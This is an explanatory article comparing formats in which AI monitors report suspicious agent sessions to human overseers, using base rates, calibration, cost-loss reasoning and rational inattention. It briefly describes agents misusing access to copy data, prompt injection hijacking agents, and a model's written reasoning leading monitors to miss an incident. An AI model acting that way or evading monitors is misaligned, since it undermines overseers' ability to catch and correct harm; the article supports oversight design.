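# Should AI monitors give human overseers probabilities, verdicts or ranked alerts?

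## What an AI monitor reports to a human overseer

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines what another AI system does and reports suspicious cases to a human overseer, who decides what to do about them. The monitored system is often an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. It writes and executes code, opens web pages and sends email, and may work unsupervised for hours. Few companies could spare the staff to review all of this activity, so the monitor reviews it instead.

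The monitor can report the probability that something is wrong, a verdict (flagged or not flagged), or a list of cases in the order the overseer should examine them. Overseers have little time, and most of the cases they open turn out to be harmless, so the form of the report can affect which cases they examine and how carefully.

### From an agent's action to a human decision

While an agent works, software logs the user's requests, the agent's messages, the commands it runs and their results. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe a monitor by how much of that log it sees, how often it stops to judge, and how it turns what it has seen into a number. Their own monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10. For most models, the researchers average five ratings of the same step, because a language model may give a different answer each time.

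That number is the score, which is internal to the monitor. A score of 83 out of 100 is a model's rating on a scale that somebody wrote into its instructions, and it does not necessarily mean an 83% chance of anything. Software then converts the score into a format such as a probability, verdict or ranked alert for the overseer, who can dismiss the case, examine the record behind it, or escalate it to someone with the authority to stop the agent or withdraw its access.

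An overseer can review an agent's actions before or after they happen. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the "offline" arrangement, in which people review transcripts of actions the agent has already taken. Many products instead pause the agent until a person approves the action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. If the overseer is slow, damage goes uncorrected for longer under offline review, and the agent sits idle when it has to wait for approval.

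### The formats

A monitor that gives verdicts flags a case when the case's score reaches a threshold and otherwise reports nothing. A probability is an estimate of how likely the case is to be a true problem. Ranked alerts list cases in the order the overseer should examine them. A graded alert falls between a verdict and a probability, using a few levels such as low, medium and high.

In an invented example, a company's coding agent has to repair a failed nightly backup. It finds another team's access key in a log file, uses the key to copy the customer database to a storage account that nobody mentioned, and reports that the backup works again. An attacker may have hijacked the agent to steal data, or this may just be a clumsy repair. The monitor's score is 83 out of 100.

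| Format | What the overseer receives | How the score of 83 leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Flagged | 83 is above the threshold of 70 |
| Graded alert | Medium | The levels are low (below 70), medium (70 to 89) and high (90 and above) |
| Probability | 6% likely to be a serious problem | Of past sessions with scores near 83, about 6 in 100 proved serious |
| Ranked alerts | 41st on today's list | 40 of today's sessions have higher scores |

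The same session can have a score of 83 and a probability of 6% without contradiction. The probability takes the most work, because someone has to collect past sessions, find out how each ended and count the outcomes. A ranking only requires comparing the day's scores, though being 41st on a quiet day may mean very little.

Real systems often combine these formats. *Back to Basics* (2026) instructs its monitor to give a suspicion score and tells it that human auditors will see only the top 1% of scores, which amounts to a ranking with a cut-off. The tool in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a yes-or-no verdict on each risky action and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A single screen could also list cases in order, with a coloured level and a percentage beside each.

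### A day with 100,000 sessions

Suppose that a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and that 20 of them contain a serious problem. The base rate, the share of all cases that are true problems, is then 0.02%. The monitor flags 90% of the serious sessions; this is its hit rate, and the other 10% is what *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) and other evaluations report as the miss rate. It also flags 1% of the harmless sessions, which is its false-alarm rate. In whole numbers the day looks like this:

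| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 98,980 | 98,982 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true problems. Here it is 18 out of 1,018, or 1.8%. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is

PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

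A monitor that catches nine problems in ten and flags only one harmless session in a hundred is therefore wrong in about 98% of its alarms. The alarms are still informative, because a flagged session is almost 90 times as likely to be serious as one picked at random. But serious sessions are so rare that most flagged sessions are harmless. For half of the alarms to be true at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.018%.

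This is mostly due to the base rate. If half of all sessions were serious, the same monitor would have a positive predictive value of 99%, and test collections are often closer to that mix than to a working day's. Pramod and colleagues write that misuse is rare in the real world "but not in a benchmark designed to study it". They avoid measures that shift with the base rate, and report how many harmful records a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. That is sensible for comparing monitors, but a 10% false-alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms on the 100,000-session day.

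The 1% in the example is realistic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds by a target false-alarm rate. At the 1% setting, the language model Kimi K3, used as the monitor, flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless records, or 0.6%. Anthropic's auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions after a second, slower check. If that rate held for whole sessions, it would still produce 400 false alarms a day.

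Twenty serious sessions in 100,000 may be high. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. The ratio gives an idea of how rare the worst cases can be, but it doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because most of the material came from tests and training and the first pass was deliberately broad.

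The overseers in the example can examine 100 cases a day. At five minutes a case, that takes a little over eight hours, whereas examining all 1,018 alarms would take about 85 hours. Actual capacity can be even smaller. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, reports that about 50 agent records a week reach manual review after automatic filtering.

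### Calibration and discrimination

Two further properties, calibration and discrimination, describe the whole range of scores rather than performance at one threshold. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated monitor gives each of 1,000 sessions a 2% probability of being serious, about 20 of them should prove serious. (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* uses "calibration" to mean setting the thresholds.) Discrimination is how well the scores separate true problems from harmless cases. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true problem scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

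Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in an email or a web page take over the agent. A monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985, while one that judged the intent of the messages in the same conversation had an AUC of 0.52.

A monitor can be well calibrated and nearly useless. If it gave every session in the example a probability of 0.02%, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the 20 that matter. Real detectors show milder versions of this problem. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for catching false statements by language models, found that the best-calibrated method, whose probabilities were off by about 8 percentage points on average, had an AUC of just 0.527. Another method was better at distinguishing true statements from false ones (AUC 0.638), but its probabilities were off by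 37 points. Only discrimination matters for a ranked list, but a probability must also be calibrated, since an overseer who reads "6%" will take it to mean six in a hundred.

All of these measures assume that someone can recognise a real problem when they see one, but people can disagree about what counts as one. For *PreAct-Bench* (2026), people with relevant education read unfinished records of an agent's actions and judged whether the agent was heading for something unethical. Their agreement averaged 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The hit rate is also hard to measure because checking alarms doesn't reveal the problems a monitor missed. Overseers who checked every alarm in the example would learn that 18 were real, but not that the monitor had missed two. Companies get around this by planting synthetic attacks and counting how many the monitor catches. GovAI points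 out that this is informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

### What a good format should achieve

The most important measure of a format is how few serious cases overseers miss for each hour they spend. If they drew 100 of the 1,018 alarms at random, they would expect to find about 1.8 of the 20 serious sessions in their eight hours. With a perfectly ordered list, they would find 18. The monitor never flagged the other two, so they count as misses either way, and a comparison of formats that starts from the flagged cases will overlook them. The measure includes time because a more detailed report takes longer to read, and a format that makes each decision a little better but twice as slow may be worse overall.

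The overseer should also handle the ninetieth case of a shift about as well as the ninth. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who works reliably for 25 cases and then gets worse with each further one. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the reviewer's decline instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that more review could make a system less safe, but not whether it does in practice.

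Every format has a threshold below which nobody looks at a case, and someone should be responsible for it. With a verdict, whoever configured the monitor sets the threshold. With a probability, each overseer sets it, and two overseers may choose differently. With a ranked list, it falls where the working day runs out (after the hundredth case, in the example), and quite possibly nobody chose it. Turan observes that teams usually set such policies by intuition. Turan's own calculation weighted letting through a catastrophic action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and on a deliberately hard set of cases, the best policy under that weighting was to send almost everything to a human. A lower ratio would have moved the threshold. The monitor's designers cannot derive the ratio from the data, because it is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

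Overseers' own confidence is a poor substitute for a monitor's report. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested an AI agent's work and inspected its outputs, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

### Why most of the evidence comes from other fields

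A good test of these formats would give overseers the same sessions with the same scores, change only the format, keep serious cases rare, and count how many the overseers miss over full shifts. Research on AI oversight includes little of this kind. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) describe the field as split between conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Their interviews with 17 developers show how people oversee agents but do not measure how well they do it. Wang and colleagues found only five papers on runtime approval, although it is popular in products. Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions.

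*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on a closely related question, how to display an agent's steps to the person checking them. With a new interface, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. None of the studies included a monitor's report, so they did not test different ways of presenting one.

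Companies that run monitors have better data but publish little of it. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI asks both companies to publish, among other things, how often reviewers escalate the attacks that reach them. Published figures can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that users of its coding tool approve 93% of the permission requests they see, but most of those requests are harmless, so careful and careless users could both have that approval rate.

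Other professions have dealt with rare events and unreliable warnings for much longer. Weather forecasters give the public a chance of rain, nurses hear alarms that mostly need no action, and caseworkers and security analysts have queues too long to finish in a day. Researchers in these fields have compared formats, or at least observed what people do with them. An obvious weakness of applying this evidence to AI is that an agent, unlike the weather, can respond to being monitored, and its own words can sway the monitor. When Anthropic re-ran newer monitors on its past incidents, they missed the case the company considered most worrying because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the systems under attack were simulated.

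## What each format keeps and discards, according to decision theory

Decision theory can show how well an overseer could do with each format if they used it perfectly. Meteorologists worked out much of the arithmetic for roughly the same choice. A farmer who hears a frost forecast, like an overseer who sees an alarm, can either accept a small, certain loss now or risk a larger one.

### The cost-loss rule

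Suppose that examining a case costs *C* and that, if the case is a true problem, the examination averts a loss *L*. Let *p* be the probability that the case is a true problem. An overseer who examines it pays *C* either way. An overseer who dismisses it loses nothing if it is harmless and *L* if it isn't, which comes to *pL* on average. Examining is therefore cheaper when *C* < *pL*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

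If an examination costs $20 and averts a loss of $1,000, *C*/*L* is 2%, so the overseer should examine every case with a probability above 2%.

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work at $10 an hour each, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his cries could then be false. A large share of false alarms alone is therefore not evidence that the threshold is wrong.

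*L* is only the loss that the examination averts, which may be much less than the whole harm. If an agent copied a customer database to a stranger's account last night, an overseer who reads the record this morning can limit the damage but not undo it. Overseers' mistakes also reduce *L*. An overseer who recognises only half of the true problems they open averts half as much loss on average, so their threshold doubles.

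Some researchers instead start from how bad each of the two possible errors is. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on security alerts, assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm and gets a threshold of 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. This is equivalent to the earlier rule, because a miss is measured here as the overseer's loss minus the cost of an examination (*L* − *C*). Turan's weighting of 50 to 1 gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%.

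### A verdict applies one ratio to everyone

When a monitor gives verdicts, its designer makes a value judgement, perhaps unknowingly, by applying one *C*/*L* to every overseer and every case. A threshold of 10%, for example, treats a loss as ten times the cost of an examination. That may suit a team whose agents work on throwaway test code, but it would be a poor choice for a team whose agents handle medical records.

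Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, described the same problem in American weather forecasting. Most users received a yes-or-no prediction of bad weather, which had to serve the whole community. If forecasters predict whichever outcome is more likely, they in effect treat everyone's *C*/*L* as 0.5. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters who won't state and defend such an assumption should issue only probabilities.

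In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology think categories are still very useful where people need a simple message or a trigger for a clear action. They ask the designers of a warning service to decide in advance how heavily a miss counts relative to a false alarm. If a miss counts 0.7 and a false alarm 0.3, for example, forecasters should warn whenever the probability exceeds 30%. They concede that no setting can be best for every user when users differ.

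Performance targets can distort or hide the judgement of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. According to Taggart and colleagues, the Bureau's annual targets for fire weather warnings were to catch at least 70% of events and to keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. A forecaster comfortably ahead on the first target late in the year, but behind on the second, would do best by warning only when the event was nearly certain, a rule nobody would choose for protecting people from fires. A designer who sets an AI monitor's threshold to produce a 1% false-alarm rate also makes this judgement, without stating it.

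A verdict can be as useful as a probability when a single overseer has time to examine every flagged case and all cases have the same *C* and *L*. If the designer sets the threshold at exactly *C*/*L*, the overseer will examine the same cases with either format. The verdict loses value when overseers have different ratios, when some cases are more harmful than others, or when there are more flagged cases than overseers can examine.

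### Murphy's comparison of forecasts

In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy compared the value of probabilistic forecasts with that of categorical forecasts, which predict that an event will or won't happen, and climatological forecasts, which give only the event's long-run frequency. Perfectly calibrated probabilities were worth more than either alternative at every value of *C*/*L*. Miscalibrated probabilities could be worth less at some ratios, but in Murphy's real and hypothetical examples, moderately miscalibrated ones were still worth more at most or all ratios.

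*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) found a similar pattern in forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe. The European weather centre ECMWF runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs with heavy rain serves as the probability. It also makes a single, more detailed forecast. On a scale from 0 (knowing only the long-run frequency) to 1 (perfect knowledge), the probabilities had the higher value at every *C*/*L*, while the single forecast had no value for users with very low or very high ratios. The two forecasts came from different model runs, so the comparison doesn't test format alone. The paper reports that the single forecast improved when it was given a probability distribution based on its past errors, but that the multiple runs were still better several days ahead.

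According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, the relative value of a yes-or-no forecast peaks when *C*/*L* equals the long-run frequency of the event. At that ratio, someone without a forecast has no reason to prefer always protecting to never protecting. If 20 in 100,000 sessions were serious, the peak would be at a loss 5,000 times the cost of an examination.

The gain from probabilities can be modest. Carter took five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle and calculated users' expenses as a percentage of the losses they could have prevented. Expenses were 10.9% with categorical forecasts, 10.3% with the best use of probabilities, and 7.8% with perfect forecasts. Switching from categorical forecasts to probabilities therefore achieved about a fifth of the saving that perfect forecasts would have, and about a sixth for forecasts of visibility.

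Even when two systems both give probabilities, which one is better may depend on the user. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares two systems for predicting solar flares. One did better for users with thresholds up to about 30%, and the other did better above that. A company choosing between AI monitors should therefore compare them at the low thresholds its overseers will use, since the monitor with the better average over all thresholds could be worse at those.

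### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result that doesn't depend on the cost-loss model. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source of information as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker could use it to achieve any level of risk that the other allowed. By Blackwell's theorem, one report is at least as useful as a second to everyone, whatever the stakes, exactly when somebody could produce the second from the first without learning anything more about the case, for example by blurring it, shortening it or adding random noise. Blackwell proved this equivalence in 1951 for problems with two possible states, such as serious and harmless, and later generalised it. QuantEcon's teaching page *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the theorem for Bayesian decision-makers, who revise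 their beliefs according to the rules of probability.

One half of the theorem holds because anyone who has a case's probability can apply the designer's threshold to it and act exactly as they would on the verdict. They can't do worse with the probability, and they may do better by choosing another threshold. The same is true of ranked and graded alerts, because anyone with the day's probabilities can sort them or divide them into levels.

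An overseer who receives only a verdict or a rank cannot recover the probability behind it. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, publishes the probability that attackers will try to exploit a known software flaw within 30 days. In *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, it shows that if these probabilities were sorted into two bins with a cutoff at 0.5, a user could not distinguish a pair of flaws at 0.499 and 0.501 from a pair at 0.001 and 0.999. FIRST recommends that anyone reporting a single number give the probability instead of the percentile, which shows only how a flaw ranks among the others.

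Blackwell's theorem doesn't settle every comparison between formats. A verdict doesn't show which flagged case is the most suspicious, and a ranking doesn't show whether even the top case passed a fixed threshold, so each can be more useful for some decisions. The theorem also doesn't favour a probability over a raw score if each score corresponds to one probability. A score of 83 and a probability of 6% are equally informative to somebody who knows the conversion table, but most overseers don't know it, which is why probabilities help.

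The guarantee that a finer report never makes anyone worse off applies to a decision-maker who uses it correctly and at no cost. For an overseer, this means assuming that:

- reading and comparing the extra detail takes no time or effort;
- the overseer understands what a probability refers to and acts on it consistently;
- the overseer knows *C* and *L*, at least roughly;
- the stated probabilities are calibrated, or the overseer knows how to correct them;
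- earlier false alarms don't change how the overseer responds to the next alarm.

Roulston and Smith modelled a case in which the last assumption fails because people respond to fewer warnings as the share of false ones rises. The best threshold for a yes-or-no warning can then be well above *C*/*L*. In one version of the model, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share of warnings that people obey equals the warning threshold. If protection costs little relative to the loss, the best threshold in that version is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But when confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced costs by less than 5%. An AI monitor looking for rare problems is closer to this second case. Roulston and Smith assumed the relationship between false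 alarms and compliance, and they describe the real one as poorly understood.

A more detailed report also leaves the overseer with more work and more of the blame for a bad decision. The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) says that explaining uncertainty well "shifts the burden and responsibility of decision making to the information user". It describes a dilemma in warnings of tornadoes and flash floods, where people need a clear instruction and hearing about uncertainty might delay them. An overseer who has a minute to stop an agent could be in a similar position.

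### The 1,018 alarms in order

The monitor in the earlier example flagged 1,018 of the day's 100,000 sessions, about 18 of them serious, and the overseers could examine 100. Suppose now that the alarms carry these calibrated probabilities:

| Probability of being serious | Alarms | Expected serious sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| About 0.5% | 958 | 4.8 |

With bare verdicts, overseers who examine 100 sessions can still expect to find about 1.8 serious ones. With a ranked list, they examine every session rated 80% or 10% likely to be serious, then 40 of the rest, and can expect to find 8 + 5 + 0.2 = 13.2. This monitor can't separate the remaining serious sessions from the harmless ones around them.

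If *C*/*L* is 2%, each serious session they find is worth 50 examinations. The formats then compare as follows, with all values measured in examinations:

| What the overseers receive | Examinations | Serious sessions found | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts in no order | 100 | 1.8 | 88 | −12 |
| Ranked list | 100 | 13.2 | 660 | 560 |
| Probabilities | 60 | 13.0 | 650 | 590 |

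The average flagged session has a 1.8% chance of being serious, just below the 2% threshold. Overseers who had only the verdicts and knew this average would save money by ignoring every alarm, including ten that were 80% likely to be serious.

Overseers with probabilities would stop after 60 cases, because examining another 40 would take more than three hours and find only 0.2 serious sessions on average. Overseers with only a ranking couldn't tell that the 61st case is a twentieth as likely to be serious as the 60th. Still, nearly all of the improvement over unranked verdicts comes from the order, and knowing when to stop adds about 5% to the net gain.

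The verdicts do badly here because the designer chose a threshold by its false-alarm rate. Flagging a case with a probability of 0.5% makes sense only if the loss is at least 200 times the cost of an examination. With a threshold of 2%, the monitor would have flagged only the top 60 cases, and the verdicts would have done as well as the probabilities. But if overseers had time for only 30 examinations, picking at random from those 60 would find 6.5 serious sessions on average, compared with 10 from a ranked list. Three grades that matched the three groups would also do as well as probabilities if the overseers knew what each grade meant, but real scores rarely fall into such neat groups.

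A daily list of the top 100 cases can hide how bad the day was. On a quiet day, every alarm might have a probability of 0.5%. The overseers would spend their eight hours on the list and probably find nothing, without knowing whether the agents had behaved well or the monitor had missed something. On a bad day, a malicious web page might hijack hundreds of agents and produce 300 alarms at 80%. The list would still have 100 cases, and it would include about 80 serious sessions and leave out about 160. The overseers would notice the bad day soon after they began opening cases, but with probabilities they could see at once that the hundredth case was still at 80%, and could call for help or pause the agents.

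### Ranking by probability times harm

Everything so far assumes that all serious cases are equally harmful. When they aren't, the cost-loss rule depends on *pL*, the expected loss that an examination would avert, and alerts should be ranked by *pL* too. Suppose one session has an 80% chance of being a problem that would cause $10,000 of damage unless someone examined it, and another has a 10% chance of being one that would cause $100,000. The expected losses are $8,000 and $10,000, so the overseer should examine the second session first, but a list ordered by probability would put it below the first.

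Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point with credit cards. A bank can rationally refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15% and a $10,000 purchase when it exceeds about 2%, so no single probability threshold is right for both.

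Harm alone is no better a guide. Security teams have long sorted software flaws by a severity score called CVSS. But CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, warns its staff that severity gives an incomplete picture of risk without the likelihood of an attack. A graded alert can blur harm and likelihood, because "high" might mean a likely problem or a damaging one.

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also consider how readily a reviewer could correct an error. They rank AI-written answers by multiplying this by the error's probability and impact, then dividing by the effort the review takes. A fairly suspicious answer with a wrong number that the reviewer can correct from a table may then rank above a very suspicious one that would take an hour to sort out.

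The researchers tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Whether ranked by risk alone or by review value, nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong. The available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the wrong answers caught by the risk ranking and about 102 of those caught by the review-value ranking. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers chose the weights for impact and ease of correction themselves. The review-value ranking also left more severe errors unreviewed than the risk ranking did. It put every answer that misrepresented the scope of its evidence below the cutoff, because such answers are hard to correct. This could be a serious defect when monitoring AI agents. A sophisticated attack may also be hard to untangle, but an overseer who can't repair the damage may still be able to stop the agent.

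### When the probabilities are wrong

A ranking's main advantage is that it can be right even when the probabilities behind it are wrong. Suppose the monitor states 99%, 60% and 20% for cases whose true probabilities are 80%, 10% and 0.5%. The order is the same, so the top 100 cases still yield 13.2 serious sessions. But an overseer who believed these numbers and used a 2% threshold would think all 1,018 alarms worth examining. If the monitor instead stated 8%, 1% and 0.05%, the overseer would stop after ten cases and miss the five serious sessions expected among the next 50.

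This kind of error is common. According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple and widely used, produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly. Elkan advises keeping the scores and finding the best threshold by experiment. That requires enough past cases with known outcomes, which are scarce when serious problems are rare.

A ranking can also survive a change in the base rate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged session is serious are the odds before anyone looked at the evidence (the prior odds), multiplied by how much more often such evidence appears in serious sessions than in harmless ones. If serious problems become rarer but the evidence keeps its meaning, only the prior odds change. After a tenfold fall, odds of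 1 to 9 become 1 to 90, and the probability drops from 10% to 1/91, or about 1.1%. In general, when the prior odds fall by a factor of *k*, the new probability is

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

The 80% cases fall to 29% and the 0.5% cases to 0.05%. The order stays the same, but at a *C*/*L* of 2%, only the ten most suspicious cases are still worth examining. An overseer who still saw "10%" on the next 50 would examine them all and find, on average, about 0.5 serious sessions.

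Much larger shifts are possible when a monitor moves from a test collection to real work. If designers calibrated it on data where half the sessions were serious, and the true base rate is 0.02%, the prior odds fall by a factor of about 5,000. A stated probability of 99% should then be 1.9%. Elkan proved a general formula for such corrections. A designer who knows both base rates can use it to correct the probabilities, but the new base rate may be hard to measure.

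Ranking by expected harm is less robust. After the tenfold fall in prior odds, the 80% chance of losing $10,000 becomes a 29% chance, with an expected loss of about $2,900. The 10% chance of losing $100,000 becomes a 1.1% chance, with an expected loss of about $1,100. The two cases swap places in the ranking, although the evidence about each is unchanged. A designer who wants to weigh harm therefore needs good probabilities, even if the overseer only sees a list.

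Even a ranking by probability alone fails when the meaning of the evidence changes. If a new version of an agent routinely borrows other teams' access keys for harmless repairs, a borrowed key is no longer much of a warning sign, and sessions that contain one will rank too high. The order can also become wrong when the base rate changes for only some cases. Suppose a software fix makes serious problems ten times rarer among coding agents but doesn't affect email agents. A coding session listed at 10% now has a true probability of 1.1%, yet it still ranks above an email session correctly listed at 5%. To restore the right order, the designer would have to correct the coding agents' probabilities before merging the two lists.

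## Theory and experiments on costly attention

Blackwell's guarantee that a finer report never makes anyone worse off holds only if using the report takes no effort. Reading does take effort, and overseers often decide in a second or two how much to put into reading an alarm. Economists model this decision with a theory called rational inattention, which explains why a sensible person might ignore every alarm from a useful monitor.

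### Rational inattention

Christopher Sims set out the theory in 2003. People have far more information in front of them than they can take in, so they choose what to notice according to what is at stake. Sims gave each person a fixed capacity for information. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) instead let people take in as much as they like at a price. In their version, a person maximises

expected payoff − λ × (information gained),

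where λ is the cost of one unit of information. It is high for someone who is tired or untrained, and for a record that is hard to follow.

The usual measure of the information gained is mutual information, the average amount by which looking reduces a person's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). It is highest, at one bit, when *p* is 0.5. An alarm with a 10% chance of being true has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and one with a 1.8% chance has only 0.13, because the overseer is already nearly sure that it is false. Looking rarely removes all the uncertainty. An overseer might skim a record, become somewhat more suspicious and decide on that basis.

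Suppose the overseer must either act on an alarm, by stopping the agent and escalating the case, or dismiss it. Acting on a true alarm gains *L*, acting on a false one costs *c*, and dismissing yields nothing either way. Matějka and McKay proved that the best strategy then has a simple form:

Pr(act | true) = *Pe*^(*L*/λ) / (*Pe*^(*L*/λ) + 1 − *P*)

Pr(act | false) = *Pe*^(−*c*/λ) / (*Pe*^(−*c*/λ) + 1 − *P*)

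*P* is the share of all such alarms that the overseer acts on, and *e* is about 2.718. If attention takes very little effort, λ is close to zero, and the overseer acts on nearly every true alarm and almost no false ones. If it takes a great deal of effort, both probabilities approach *P*, so the overseer treats true and false alarms alike.

### When an overseer dismisses an alarm without looking

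*P* also has to be consistent with the two formulas. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is true before anyone looks, then

*P* = *p* × Pr(act | true) + (1 − *p*) × Pr(act | false).

Dividing both sides by *P* and letting *P* shrink towards zero gives the point at which it first pays to act on any of the alarms:

*pe*^(*L*/λ) + (1 − *p*)*e*^(−*c*/λ) = 1.

Below that point, the overseer does best to dismiss every alarm, and nobody has a reason to read a record that won't change their decision. Solving for *p*, the overseer looks only if

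*p* > (1 − *e*^(−*c*/λ)) / (*e*^(*L*/λ) − *e*^(−*c*/λ)).

There is also an upper cutoff, *e*^(*L*/λ) times the lower one, above which the overseer acts without looking. *Human and Machine*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, derives both cutoffs from Matějka and McKay's rule.

For illustration, let *L*/λ be 3 and *c*/λ be 0.5. The lower cutoff is then about 2.0% and the upper one about 40.6%. (Someone who had no chance to look would act above *c*/(*L* + *c*), or 14.3%.) These values are invented, but they show what can happen to the 1,018 alarms from the monitor in the earlier example, with and without their division into three groups:

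| Alarms | Probability of being serious | What the overseer does | Serious sessions acted on | Harmless sessions acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,018, undivided | 1.8% | Dismisses without looking | 0 of 18 | 0 |
| Top 10 | 80% | Acts without looking | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Next 50 | 10% | Looks, then decides | 4.2 of 5 | 6.2 of 45 |
| Other 958 | About 0.5% | Dismisses without looking | 0 of 4.8 | 0 |

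The overseer ignores the monitor when given bare verdicts, but acts on about 12 of the 18 serious sessions when given the groups. Neither result depends on fatigue or distrust, because the overseer in the model never tires and knows exactly how good the monitor is. Exhaustion is therefore not the only possible reason that nurses respond slowly to alarms that are usually false.

In this model, the overseer stops all ten agents in the 80% group based on the monitor's output alone, including two that were doing nothing wrong. This may worry a designer who wants a human to check the most suspicious cases. The overseer instead examines the middle group, where attention can change the decision, but gains only about a third of the information that a complete examination would give. In effect, the overseer reads until the probability either rises to 41% or falls to 2%, and so dismisses one in six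 of the serious sessions in that group.

The cutoff depends heavily on λ. If attention took 6% less effort, the cutoff would fall just below 1.8% and the overseer would start to look at some of the undivided alarms. If it took twice as much effort, as it might late in a shift, the cutoff would rise to 6.0%. Doubling *L* would have a proportionally much larger effect, lowering the cutoff to about 0.1%.

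The theory may also underestimate the effort of checking rare events, because it measures effort by how much uncertainty a check removes. Finding out for certain whether an alarm with a 1.8% chance of being true is real removes 0.13 bits of uncertainty, so the theory treats it as about an eighth of the effort of settling a 50–50 question. But an agent's record is just as long in both cases. If effort depends on the length of the record, overseers may well dismiss alarms at higher probabilities than the formula suggests.

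### How well people fit the theory

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students in New York. Each screen showed red and blue balls, usually 100 of them, and participants chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could be right every time, and a few did. The others' mistakes reflect how much effort they thought the money was worth.

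One experiment, with 52 participants, varied the reward for correctly judging whether a screen had 49 or 51 red balls. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The behavior of 81% of participants was consistent with some cost of attention, though the costs varied greatly. Some people guessed at every reward, some were nearly perfect even at the lowest, and others tried harder when the reward was larger. A company's overseers may differ as much, so one might read a list of alarms carefully while another only glances at it.

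The stakes were tiny. The experimenters paid for only one of each person's 200 answers, so a correct answer was worth an average of 1 cent at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest.

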